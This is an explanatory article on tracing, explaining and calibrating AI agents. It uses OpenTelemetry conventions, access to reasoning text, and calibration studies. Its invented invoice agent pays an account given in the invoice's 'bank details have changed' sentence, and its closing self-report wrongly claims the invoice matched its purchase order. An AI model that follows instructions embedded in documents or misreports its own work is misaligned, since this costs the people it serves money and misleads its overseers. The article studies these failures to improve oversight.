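# Explainability and observability for AI agents: what execution traces, confidence scores and logged reasoning reveal

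## What an agent's run records, and what an explanation of it must do

An AI agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, usually a call to a software tool, sees the result and chooses again. Coding assistants, research assistants and office-automation products now work this way. A task may take dozens of steps, and some of them change things outside the model, such as a file, a customer record or a bank balance. The people who build, use or are responsible for such a system need to find out afterwards what it did and why. Observability means recording enough about a running system to reconstruct what it did. The term comes from control theory, where a system is observable if you can work out its internal state from its outputs. Explainability means giving a person a true and usable account of why the system behaved as it did.

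Three kinds of record serve these aims. An execution trace lists the agent's operations, with their times and sometimes their contents. A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that a step or a whole task will succeed. Reasoning text is what a model writes before it acts or answers. Each can be complete as a record without explaining why the agent acted as it did.

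### The agent loop

At step t the world is in some state sₜ, which might include the contents of a company's accounts and its suppliers' databases. The model receives only a context hₜ, which contains the task and all earlier actions and observations: hₜ = (task, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁). From this context it samples an action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | hₜ). The surrounding software carries out the action, and the world moves to state sₜ₊₁. The software then adds the action and the resulting observation oₜ to the context for the next step. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer instead of calling a tool, or when it reaches a limit on steps or cost. One complete attempt at a task is a run, and formal papers call its sequence of states, actions and observations a trajectory.

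Researchers developed much of the older work on explainable AI for simpler cases, such as a model that scores loan applications. Such a model takes one input x and returns one output y = f(x), and an explanation identifies the parts of x that affected y. An agent's run differs in several ways, most of which an explanation of the final answer alone would miss. The input at step five consists partly of the agent's own earlier output, so a mistake at step two can pass through several sensible-looking steps before anything visibly goes wrong. Some actions are irreversible. Because the model samples its actions, a second run from the same starting point may take another path.

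### An invented example: the invoice agent

In an invented example, a company gives an agent the text of invoice 1043 and the instruction "Check this against its purchase order and pay it if they match." The invoice is from a paper supplier, for €4,820 under order 77. It also includes the sentence "Our bank details have changed" and gives an account ending in 310. The company's purchase order has the same amount but an account ending in 902. The agent pays €4,820 to the account ending in 310.

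That run produces six spans. A span is the record of one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, and its "parent" is the span of the operation that called it. The linked spans form the execution trace.

| Span | Parent | Kind | Time (s) | Status | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | agent run | 0.0–9.4 | OK | Instruction; text of invoice 1043 | Closing message from F |
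| B | A | model call | 0.1–2.0 | OK | Instruction and invoice | Request to look up order 77 |
| C | A | tool call (look up order) | 2.1–2.5 | OK | Order 77 | €4,820; account ending 902 |
| D | A | model call | 2.6–5.9 | OK | Everything so far | Request to pay €4,820 to account ending 310 |
| E | A | tool call (pay) | 6.0–7.1 | OK | €4,820; account ending 310 | Payment accepted |
| F | A | model call | 7.2–9.3 | OK | Everything so far | "Invoice 1043 matches its purchase order. I paid it." |

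Every status is OK because the status field records only whether an operation finished without a software error. The payment service accepted a well-formed request, so that step is marked OK whether or not the money should have gone to that recipient.

Spans like these come from code around the model. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that most logging methods sit inside the agent's own framework, as wrappers and callbacks that run whenever the agent calls a model or a tool. A smaller group intercepts traffic from outside the framework, at a gateway or in the operating system, and few methods do both. Interception can catch effects that the framework misses, but someone then has to match each intercepted event to the agent step that caused it.

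### From spans to a graph

An execution graph starts with one node for each span. The parent column supplies the call edges, which here are five arrows from A to B, C, D, E and F. These edges make B through F siblings, so they do not show that the model call in B led to the lookup in C. Real traces often have this shape. In OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*, where an agent looks up the weather in Paris, the two model calls and the tool call between them are "likely to be siblings if there is an encompassing span".

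Start times supply the order edges from B to C, C to D, D to E, and E to F. These edges make the graph look like a story, but they only show the order in which the steps started.

Drawing data-flow edges requires the contents of the spans. Order number 77 appears in B's output and in C's input, so an arrow runs from B to C. The purchase order passes from C to D, and the amount and account number pass from D to E. In the Paris example, the tool call's identifier makes such matching reliable because the same string appears in the model's request, on the tool span and in the message that returns the result. Each model call also receives the whole history again, so D gets material from A, B and C, and F gets material from all five earlier spans. A careful drawing of this small run has eleven data-flow arrows, not counting the one that carries F's message back to A.

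Some of those arrows support firm conclusions. Two cells of the table confirm that the payment tool received the account ending in 310 because D's output contained it. The arrows don't explain why D produced that account. Its input held both account numbers and the sentence about changed bank details. The model may have compared only the amounts and copied the account from the invoice, detected the mismatch and treated the sentence as an update, or followed the sentence as an instruction. All three explanations fit the same six spans. A call edge shows how a programmer structured the software, an order edge shows what came earlier, and a data-flow edge shows what the model had available, but none of them establishes what the model used.

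To learn more than the original trace can show, someone has to experiment on the model by changing the input and running D again. Suppose a developer deletes only the sentence about bank details, then samples D twenty times with the sentence and twenty times without it. If payments to 310 mostly stop when the sentence is gone, it mattered. If they continue at the same rate, simple copying looks more likely. Even this experiment would not distinguish "accepted an update" from "obeyed an order".

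### What the standard trace keeps and leaves out

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for recording how software runs. Its semantic conventions standardize the names and meanings of fields, so that one company's monitoring product can read another company's traces. The conventions for generative AI include span types specifically for agents.

The April 2026 text of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires two fields on a span such as A, the operation name and the model provider's name. The span must also include the agent's name, identifier and version, the requested model and the class of any error, where these exist. The конventions recommend recording token counts, sampling temperature and the reason the model stopped. For tool calls such as C and E, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client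 AI spans* requires only the operation name and, if the call failed, an error class. It recommends including the tool's name, type and description, and the call's identifier.

Tool arguments and results are opt-in, and both carry a warning about sensitive information. The same holds for instructions to the model, user messages and model outputs, which recording software should leave out unless a user turns them on. OpenTelemetry's reasons are storage costs, regulation and the need to separate access to operational data from access to user data. These are good reasons, but the effect on the invoice case is severe. Under the default, the table keeps its first five columns and loses the last two. A reviewer could see that the agent called a payment tool at 6.0 seconds and that the call succeeded, but not the amount or either account number. Most of the data-flow edges would also be missing,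 leaving a graph of calls and times.

A company that wants the contents can record them on the spans, which the conventions suggest for settings such as pre-production testing. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, the conventions recommend storing the contents separately and putting only a reference on each span. The April text still lists a common format for those references as work to do. It also allows a company's own code to alter the contents before they reach the trace, for instance to remove bank details, so an auditor who reads a logged prompt should ask whether it matches, word for word, what the model received.

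All of this is still provisional. The generative AI fields are marked "Development", and the only stable field on a tool span is the error class. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News*, a monthly digest from a monitoring company, dates the conventions' move to their own repository to June 2026, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice confirms that the old pages are no longer maintained. Wang's (2026) *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, written for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that on 21 August the new repository was still marked Development and had no official release. Datadog's edition summaries up to October mention no stable release either. Older recording software is meant to keep emitting the old version of the conventions unless a user opts in to the new one, so two traces from the same week may use different names for the same thing.

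The six invoice spans also don't show who authorized the agent to make payments, or up to what amount. Wang and colleagues found that agent logs generally contain rich operational detail, but that fewer logging methods capture the model's reasoning or the permissions behind an action.

### AgentGraph: software that draws the graph

Long traces are tedious to read, and several products now turn them into diagrams. *AgentGraph*, by Wu, Cho and colleagues, describes a system from the company Holistic AI and University College London that draws nodes for agents, tasks, tools, inputs, outputs and humans, rather than just one node per span. Labelled edges show that an agent "uses" a tool, a task "produces" an output, one task comes "next" after another, or a human "intervenes". The invoice run would become an agent node, task nodes for checking and paying, two tool nodes, an input node for the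 invoice and an output node for the payment.

The conversion starts with simple rules that strip noise from the log. The software then gives each remaining line a stable number and cuts a long log into overlapping windows. A language model extracts a small graph from each window, choosing only from the fixed lists of node and edge types, and a validator rejects anything outside those lists. Finally, the software merges the small graphs and removes duplicates. Each node and edge links to the numbered lines behind it, so a reader can click on "agent uses payment tool" and see the log entry.

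That link is the most useful part of the design because it lets readers check a graph that a language model drew and that may contain mistakes. But it only helps them check what is in the graph. A reader who clicks through every element will still not notice an edge that the model left out, such as one for the account number that did not match. Wu and colleagues argue that grounding each element in the log reduces the risk of invented elements, but they report no measurement of the graphs' accuracy and no user study.

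AgentGraph also has a module that reconstructs the prompts behind parts of the graph and reruns them with changes. Some changes try to talk the model out of its safety rules, while others create matched versions that differ in a person's gender or race. A statistical step then attributes changes in behaviour to particular tools, entities or relations. This is the right type of evidence for a "why" question, because the module changes the prompt and observes the effect. However, the tests use reconstructed prompts, so their results apply to the original run only as far as those prompts match the originals.

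### Where confidence scores come from

The model call in D could come with a number attached, and software can obtain that number in three ways.

A developer can get a confidence score by asking the model for one. For example, the prompt can include "How likely is it that this payment is correct, from 0 to 1?", and the model might answer 0.95. This takes little extra computation and works with any model, but the score is also generated text, so it can be unreliable in the same ways as the rest of the output.

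Token probabilities give a number without asking. A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text, and assigns each one a probability given everything before it. For an action made of tokens w₁ to wₙ, the probability of the whole is the product

p = p(w₁ | h) × p(w₂ | h, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | h, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

If the account number takes four tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99, their product is about 0.93. The product shrinks as text gets longer, so developers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is about 0.98. Both figures measure how expected the wording was. A model that copies digits from an invoice will assign each digit a probability near 1, regardless of who owns the account. Developers also need access to the token probabilities to calculate either figure, and some hosted services don't provide them.

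In repeated sampling, the software runs D ten times on the same input and scores each action by the share of samples that choose it. If eight samples request payment to 310 and two stop to ask a human, the score for paying is 0.8. The score measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 1. The method takes ten model calls. With an agent, unlike a question-answering system, the software also has to stop each sample before E, because otherwise the company would pay its supplier eight times.

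So one decision can have scores of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.8, all calculated correctly. A score also needs a clearly defined event, since "the payment will go through" and "the payment will reach the supplier" should get very different scores here. Nobody can judge from a single run whether any of these scores is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often such decisions turn out right. None of the eight fields that OpenTelemetry lists for a standard tool span holds a score, so the developer has to compute one and attach it.

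### Reasoning text, and who gets to read it

Many current models write intermediate text, called reasoning or the chain of thought, before they take an action. In D it might read: "Order 77 shows €4,820. The invoice total is €4,820. These match, so proceed to payment." OpenTelemetry can record this text as a part of the model's output labelled "reasoning", but it is opt-in, like the rest of the contents. The number of reasoning tokens has a separate attribute. A reviewer whose trace omits the contents can therefore see that the model wrote 600 tokens of reasoning before it requested the payment, but can't read them.

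Often the customer has no raw reasoning text to log. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, as of November 2026, no setting returns the raw chain of thought of its Claude models. A customer may request a summary, which a different model writes. By default, recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, return no summary either. Their responses contain an empty text field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software passes back so that the model can continue its work. The customer pays for the full reasoning tokens in every case. Several recent models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

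OpenAI has a similar policy. Its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide from the time of its o3 and o4-mini models, says that users see only summaries of reasoning tokens, for safety reasons. OpenAI's guide to its current models still describes these tokens as "internal". But for its open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how hosts can return the raw text. It notes that OpenAI's own hosted models do not offer this for now. An organisation that needs complete reasoning text in its own logs can therefore get it by using an open-weight model.

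This leaves a reviewer several steps away from the computation that produced the payment request. The model wrote raw text on the way to the request, and another model may then have summarized that text. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a customer who holds the original only in encrypted form cannot compare the two. Some research tools supply reasoning where none was logged. Wang and colleagues describe one, Watson, that reconstructs candidate reasoning from an agent's visible inputs and outputs. They point out that this text is inferred and did not come from the agent. A log should label it as inferred, because on screen it looks the same as reasoning the agent wrote.

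### A plausible explanation and a faithful one

"The amounts matched, so I paid" is a plausible explanation because it is coherent, agrees with the trace, and would satisfy most accountants. To be faithful, it must also state what actually produced the behaviour. Suppose the developer changes the purchase order to €2,000 and the agent still pays €4,820. Then the match between the amounts was not the reason it paid. Readers cannot detect this by reading the explanation more closely, since a false reason can be as fluent as a true one. Experimenters have to vary the supposed cause and see whether the action changes.

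Part of an explanation can be checked more easily, by comparing it with the trace. The closing message in F is a self-report, meaning something an agent says about its own work. Its claim "I paid it" agrees with span E, but its claim that the invoice "matches its purchase order" conflicts with span C, where the account number differs. An explanation that passes this sort of check is faithful to the trace. The check catches false claims about what the agent did, but it doesn't test claims about the agent's motives.

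Interpretability research instead studies the model's internals, which are its learned weights and the activity inside the network as it processes a particular input. In principle, an investigator could look in D for an internal signal that corresponds to "these bank details have changed", suppress it, and see whether the payment request changes. That requires access to the weights, which customers of hosted models do not have. A monitoring dashboard offers observability, but its maker may call it explainable AI because it displays the agent's steps. The steps show what happened, while an explanation has to establish why the agent did one thing rather than another, in this case why it paid the account ending in 310 and not the one ending in 902, or why it did not stop to ask.

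### What each reviewer wants to know

The developer who built the invoice agent wants to know where to fix it, so a useful explanation identifies the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. Step D is the obvious candidate, though a developer might prefer to change the payment tool so that it rejects any account missing from the supplier file. The full trace with its contents suits this work, and the developer has the time and training to read it.

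An accounts clerk who uses the agent instead needs to know whether to let this payment go through, preferably before E, and has perhaps ten seconds to decide. Six spans are a poor explanation for the clerk, and a confidence score of 0.95 may be worse if it hides the mismatch. A message such as "The account on the invoice differs from the one on file" would be enough.

Auditors care more about the full set of payments than about any one of them. They ask whether the company's rules allowed the agent to pay this amount to a new account, whether the logs are complete, and whether anyone could have altered them. A regulator asks whether the company kept the records the law requires and can show that it controlled the system. Wu and colleagues write that risk officers cannot audit agents' decisions, regulators lack the means to verify compliance, and developers struggle to diagnose errors.

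Their list leaves out the paper supplier, which never used the agent and is still waiting for €4,820. The supplier wants to know why the money did not arrive, who is responsible and how to get the decision corrected. It has no login to the monitoring system, and the customer or the model's provider holds the trace, the score and the reasoning text, so the supplier has to rely on whatever explanation someone else chooses to write.

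## Confidence scores: what can be proved and what has been measured

A few hundred payments could show whether 0.95, 0.93 or 0.8 was the right score for the invoice agent's decision, but one payment cannot. A confidence score c is calibrated if, for every value p that the score takes, a fraction p of the cases scored p succeed. With Y = 1 for success and Y = 0 for failure, this means Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p. Testing this requires a set of finished runs, each judged a success or failure.

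### Three ways to measure a score

Suppose the agent has paid ten invoices. It gave five of the payments a score of 0.9, and four of those reached the right account. It gave the other five a score of 0.6, and two of those reached the right account.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between scores and success rates. An analyst sorts the cases into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

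ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |success rate in bin m − mean score in bin m|,

where nₘ is the number of cases in bin m and n is the total. The invoices with a score of 0.9 have a success rate of 0.8, a gap of 0.1. Those with a score of 0.6 have a success rate of 0.4, a gap of 0.2. The ECE is therefore 0.15.

The Brier score is the mean of (c − Y)² over all cases, and lower is better. Here it is 0.225. Confident mistakes raise the score the most. The one failed payment with a confidence score of 0.9 contributes more than a third of the total.

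AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random scores would get 0.5 on average. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The success has the higher score in 12 pairs, the lower score in 2 and the same score in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 10/2) / 24, or about 0.71.

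If all ten invoices were given a score of 0.6, their overall success rate, the scores would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help a clerk decide which payments to check. A developer might instead notice that invoices scored 0.9 have a success rate of 0.8 and those scored 0.6 have a success rate of 0.4, and change the scores to match.

| Score for the ten invoices | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
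|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9 or 0.6) | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Constant (0.6) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Relabelled (0.8 or 0.4) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The relabelling, known as recalibration, removes the calibration error but does not change the AUROC, because the invoices stay in the same order. A large fall in ECE can therefore come from recalibration alone, which adds no information about which runs will fail.

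In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) survey 120 papers and report their own experiments. They recommend reporting a calibration gap, a score such as the Brier score and a ranking measure together, because each can put a different method first. They also warn that expected calibration error (ECE) changes with the number and placement of bins, and that small samples inflate it.

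### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated run

Multiplying an agent's confidence scores for each step can give the wrong score for the whole run, even when every step's score is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin example.

Their imaginary agent takes two steps, and the run succeeds only if both do. One flip of a fair coin decides both outcomes. In the first case, both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a constant score of 1/2 is calibrated for each. Multiplying the scores gives 1/4, but the run succeeds half the time. In the second case, step one succeeds only on heads and step two only on tails. Each step still succeeds half the time, so the calibrated scores and their product are the same, but the run always fails. No formula that uses only the step scores can therefore give the run's correct probability of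 success in both cases.

What differs is the correlation between the steps. If p₁ and p₂ are the two steps' success rates and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, then

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

For two steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the product is 0.81 and each square root is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. If the correlation is 0.5, the true probability that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855. The error is modest because the true probability for two such steps must lie between 0.8 and 0.9. For twenty steps at 0.9, the product is about 0.12, but the true probability could lie anywhere from 0, if every run has at least one failed step, to 0.9, if all the failures fall in the same runs.

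Multiplication does give the exact probability that every step succeeds, q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T, if q_t is the probability that step t succeeds given that all the earlier steps did. In the coin example, q₂ is 1 when both steps need heads and 0 when they need opposite sides, which gives the correct probabilities of 1/2 and 0. But estimating q₄₀ requires many runs in which the first 39 steps all succeeded, and such unbroken runs become scarce as the number of steps grows.

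All of this assumes that a single failed step fails the run, but many agents can recover by retrying a failed tool call or changing their plan. Suppose an agent has two independent steps, each with a 0.9 chance of success, and repairs half of the runs in which something goes wrong. It then succeeds in 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.905 of its runs, which is higher than the success rate of either step. Lin and colleagues note that the arithmetic still works if a successful step is redefined as one after which the run can still succeed. A run then succeeds exactly when all its steps do. However, nobody can tell from the trace whether a step meets that definition while the agent is working, and estimating whether it does is the same problem as forecasting whether the run will succeed.

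How much the correlation matters in practice depends on how accurate the step scores are. Lin and colleagues had the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B answer chains of four unrelated questions, and counted a chain as a success only if all four answers were right. Of the chains of school mathematics problems that shared one context, 42% succeeded. The product of the model's real accuracies was 0.372, so ignoring the correlation underestimated the success rate by about 0.05. The product of its stated confidences averaged 0.840. Compounded over four steps, overconfidence caused an error almost ten times as large as ignoring the correlation did, and in the opposite direction, so a developer who multiplies step scores should first check that they are accurate.

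Unrelated questions are a weak test of correlation between steps, because no answer depends on an earlier one. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, each action changes what the agent can do next. The researchers counted a step as wrong if an expert planning program judged that it moved the agent further from its goal. Over 20 steps, multiplying one model's actual step accuracies gave 49.0%, but 62.2% of its runs had no wrong step. The product was too low because successes and failures clustered in particular runs.

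### How forecasts drift during a run

Instead of multiplying, a developer can ask the agent at every step how likely the whole run is to succeed. To measure how well calibrated these forecasts are, Lin and colleagues define trajectory-checkpoint ECE (TC-ECE). It applies the ECE formula to every forecast in every run, comparing each with that run's final outcome. A developer can therefore compute it by judging only the final outcomes, without judging individual steps.

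The test used HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers draw on more than one encyclopedia article. The agent, again built on Qwen2.5-32B, could search for an article or give its answer, and had at most six steps. It answered 65.7% of 300 questions correctly and produced 954 forecasts. The TC-ECE was 0.125, which seems tolerable, but the forecasts look much worse when broken down by step.

| Step | Success rate | Mean forecast | Gap (forecast minus success rate) | Runs that reached the step | Gap after recalibration |
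|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.657 | 0.490 | −0.166 | 300 | −0.072 |
| 2 | 0.659 | 0.634 | −0.025 | 299 | −0.027 |
| 3 | 0.680 | 0.842 | +0.163 | 256 | +0.014 |
| 4 | 0.345 | 0.624 | +0.278 | 55 | +0.263 |
| 5 | 0.276 | 0.559 | +0.283 | 29 | +0.316 |
| 6 | 0.133 | 0.453 | +0.320 | 15 | +0.414 |

The agent was underconfident at the start of its runs and overconfident at the end. The six gaps almost cancel when weighted by the number of runs, leaving about +0.01. TC-ECE takes absolute values and so avoids total cancellation, but a forecast that is too low at step one can still offset one that is too high at step five if both are in the same bin.

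Most runs ended at step three, so those that reached step four were mainly the ones going badly. The agent lowered its forecasts from 0.842 at step three to 0.453 at step six, but the success rate fell much further. Although the last rows contain few runs, the shift is clear. The gap between forecast and success rate was 0.381 higher over steps four to six than over steps one and two (95% interval 0.248 to 0.505).

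The researchers recalibrated the forecasts by fitting one correction to all of them together. This lowered the headline figure, TC-ECE, to 0.028, but the gap at step six grew from +0.320 to +0.414. The correction takes only the forecast as input, so it adjusts a 0.6 at step two and a 0.6 at step six identically. A monitor deciding whether to interrupt a struggling agent would rely on the forecasts that the correction failed to fix.

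The researchers also built a baseline that estimates the chance of success only from the number of steps taken so far. Its calibration error (TC-ECE) was lower than that of the agent's own forecasts, at 0.046 against 0.125, while the agent's AUROC was slightly better, at 0.591 against 0.562. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so these runs do not show that the agent's stated confidence predicts success better than a step count.

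Such a baseline must use only information available to a live monitor. Of the runs that ended after exactly three steps, 77.1% succeeded, compared with 13.3% of those that reached the six-step limit. A predictor that uses the final length therefore gets an AUROC of 0.645, but that length is unknown until the run ends.

Lin and colleagues then repeated the HotpotQA test with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and ran two smaller open-weight models on ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. In the table, "early" and "late" refer to steps 1–2 and 4–6 for HotpotQA, and to the first and last ten steps for ALFWorld.

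| Task and model | Success rate | TC-ECE of forecasts | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.657 | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.717 | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.514 | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.317 | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen but was worse calibrated, and its forecasts were too high at every step. Only 13 of its forecasts came late in a run, so the estimate of its overconfidence there is very uncertain. All four combinations became more overconfident as runs went on, but their calibration differed at the start.

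The results for ranking also differed. Gemini's forecasts separated successes from failures better than the step counter, whose AUROC was 0.495 because nearly all of Gemini's runs had a similar length. On ALFWorld, the step counter did much better than the model's own forecasts, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.533 on the Qwen runs, because failed runs there tend to use up the budget while successful ones finish early.

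Llama's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.293, so far below chance that a reviewer would have done better choosing runs at random than trusting those with higher forecasts. Recalibration turned the forecasts into almost exactly the constant score from the invoice example. TC-ECE fell below 0.001 and AUROC rose to 0.498. By calibration error alone, the recalibrated forecast would have ranked best of those tested, even though it gave almost no indication of which runs would succeed.

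The ALFWorld agents also gave a separate confidence score for each action. These scores were too low at all 50 steps, while the same agents' forecasts for the whole run were far too high near the end. Checking one type of score therefore doesn't establish whether the other is accurate.

The researchers tested three open-weight models and one commercial model on three kinds of task, but the commercial model attempted only the short one. They state that the results apply to those configurations and do not support general claims about agents or stated confidence. The firmest lesson is that anyone who deploys such a score should compare it with a step counter on their own agent's runs, looking at early and late steps separately.

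### Holistic Trajectory Calibration: correcting the score from token probabilities

Stated confidence is only one source of scores. The probabilities that a model assigns to its own tokens contain more detail, and Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, use them to score whole runs. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), reduces the token probabilities of a run to 48 numbers:

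- 19 describe how confidence changes from one step to the next, such as the largest single drop.
- 14 describe the first and last steps.
- 10 describe how much the probabilities vary within steps.
- 5 describe the run's length and how its tokens are spread over the steps.

For the invoice agent, these would include the change in average token probability across its three model calls and the spread of probabilities in its final message.

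A logistic model then turns the 48 numbers x into a score, c = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)). The weights w and the constant b come from fitting the model to past runs with known outcomes. One version of HTC penalizes the weights so that many become zero, which suits small datasets and shows developers which features the score depends on. Features of the first and last steps most often had the largest weight.

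The team tested HTC on eight benchmarks, with at most 500 runs from each. Another language model judged whether the answers were right, and it agreed with human experts in 90–95% of the cases they checked. The most striking result was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard expert questions, where ECE fell from 0.656 for the agent's stated confidence to 0.031 for HTC. AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644, and HTC's AUROC varied by about 0.02 between repeated experiments.

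The new scores are much more useful than the old ones to a manager who is deciding whether to use the agent for such questions. The old scores were wrong by about 66 percentage points on average, while the new ones give a fair idea of how many answers will be correct. But they are barely more useful to a reviewer who has to decide which answers to trust. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, the new score ranks the right one first about 64 times in 100, compared with 61 before.

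In a further experiment that supports this reading, Zhang and colleagues fitted HTC to runs from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and applied it unchanged to Humanity's Last Exam. ECE jumped to 0.504, while AUROC stayed within 0.001 of its earlier value, at 0.645. The calibrator still ranked runs about as well as before, but its scores no longer matched how often the agent succeeded. Calibration can disappear when the workload changes, and a reviewer who sees only the score would be unable to tell.

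HTC improved the ranking more on other benchmarks. AUROC rose from 0.593 to 0.706 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 0.655 to 0.752 on the factual questions of SimpleQA. The team also trained a general version on seven benchmarks and tested it on the eighth, GAIA, whose 165 tasks require planning and several tools. This version was better calibrated than one trained on GAIA itself, with an ECE of 0.118 against 0.142, but it ranked the runs less well, with an AUROC of 0.647 against 0.686.

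Zhang and colleagues report their highest AUROC, 0.843, on pooled runs from seven benchmarks. That figure probably overstates how well the method works. Some benchmarks are far easier than others, so a score can have a high AUROC on the pooled set if it is typically higher for runs from the easier benchmarks. The five features for length and token use reach 0.783 on their own.

HTC needs token probabilities, so its experiments covered only models that provide them. It also needs labelled runs. When Lin and colleagues fitted simpler corrections to their HotpotQA runs, just 25 labelled runs improved calibration in about three quarters of their trials, but adding more did not improve the step counter's ranking. HTC's main experiments scored complete runs. A score that depends on the closing message comes too late to stop a payment made during the run, although the HTC team suggests applying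 the same features to unfinished runs.

### Training an agent to forecast its own outcome

If better processing of existing scores adds little information about which runs will fail, perhaps the model can learn to produce better scores. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trains an agent to write a forecast from 0 to 100 alongside every action. The reward depends on whether the whole attempt succeeds, whereas earlier training methods mostly rewarded confidence that matched the correctness of the current answer or step.

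Training uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares each attempt with the group's average. The outcomes of those attempts serve as the labels, so no separate labelling is needed. Each forecast c receives a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², which is one minus the Brier score, where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average reward is highest when the forecast equals the true chance of success. If that chance is 0.3, a forecast of 0.3 averages a reward of 0.79, while a forecast of 0.9 averages 0.43.

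The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on live ALFWorld tasks. Hathidara tried four versions of the reward, and ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. As with HTC, most of that improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the average forecast also dropped, from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Failed runs last longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and an agent could greatly lower its ECE just by predicting a low chance of success at every step. Hathidara acknowledges this and looks elsewhere for evidence of foresight.

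In the first three steps of each run, where the number of steps doesn't help predict success, the forecasts' AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. A control agent rewarded only for writing its forecast in the right format reached 0.708. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest forecasts, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Across all runs, 20% succeeded. The agent's success rate on the tasks hardly changed.

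That improvement could come from two different abilities. An invoice agent might learn that invoices in foreign currencies often go wrong, or it might notice that it has mishandled the current one. Hathidara separates these by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, which controls for the task's difficulty. On ALFWorld, the trained agent was no better than before at telling such attempts apart, and none of the four rewards met the standard the study set in advance. The agent had learned earlier which tasks it tends to fail. On TextWorld, another text-based game, it got better at telling apart attempts at the same task during the first three steps, but that gain disappeared over the full run.

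An agent like this could help a company sort work in advance, for example by sending the hardest invoices to a person. It would be poor at flagging an ordinary invoice that has just gone wrong. The same-task comparisons on ALFWorld used only 7 to 13 tasks per reward, so they could have missed a real but modest effect.

A separate experiment trained the model on recorded runs, and its results show how easily run length can be mistaken for forecasting ability. The trained model's forecasts reached an AUROC of 0.681 on ALFWorld, 0.722 on TextWorld and 0.850 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799, beating the forecasts on ALFWorld and TextWorld. After a statistical adjustment for both quantities, the forecasts still had AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, so they contained some information beyond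 step number and output length.

The evidence is early. The live results cover two text games, each version of the reward had a single training run, and the live WebShop test was inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded. A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, improved only slightly, from 0.697 to 0.729. Only someone who can train the model can use the method.

### The same risk, a different response

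Even a perfect forecast of error doesn't determine whether an agent should ask for help, because that also depends on how much money asking would save. Suppose the invoice agent has a 20% chance of being wrong in each of three cases, and asking a clerk costs €5 of working time and always catches the mistake. If the agent is about to send €4,820 that the company could not get back, carrying on has an expected loss of 0.2 × €4,820 = €964, so asking saves €959 on average. If the agent is about to save a draft that a colleague can correct for €10, carrying on has an expected loss of only €2, so asking wastes €3. If the money has already gone, asking wastes the full €5.

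Lin and colleagues adopt a quantity from earlier work, the intervention advantage, that makes this precise. For a possible intervention i after the history hₜ, it is

Aᵢ(hₜ) = E[U | do i, hₜ] − E[U | continue, hₜ],

where U is the value of the outcome, including costs, and E is the average over what might happen next. Intervening makes sense when the result is positive. Their own examples are an agent that opens the wrong file, which is easy to undo, and one that emails the wrong person, which is not.

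Monitoring software commonly stops the agent when its estimated risk passes a threshold. That is the best rule only if the benefit of stopping always rises with the risk. This holds in the textbook case where the system either answers or declines for a fixed penalty. But an agent's options and their penalties change as it works, and it can do more than stop or continue. The same score of 0.8 could occur when the instruction is ambiguous, when the agent lacks a fact, or when a tool returned something odd. The agent should ask the user in the first case, while looking the fact up would help more in the second, and it could rerun the query in the third.

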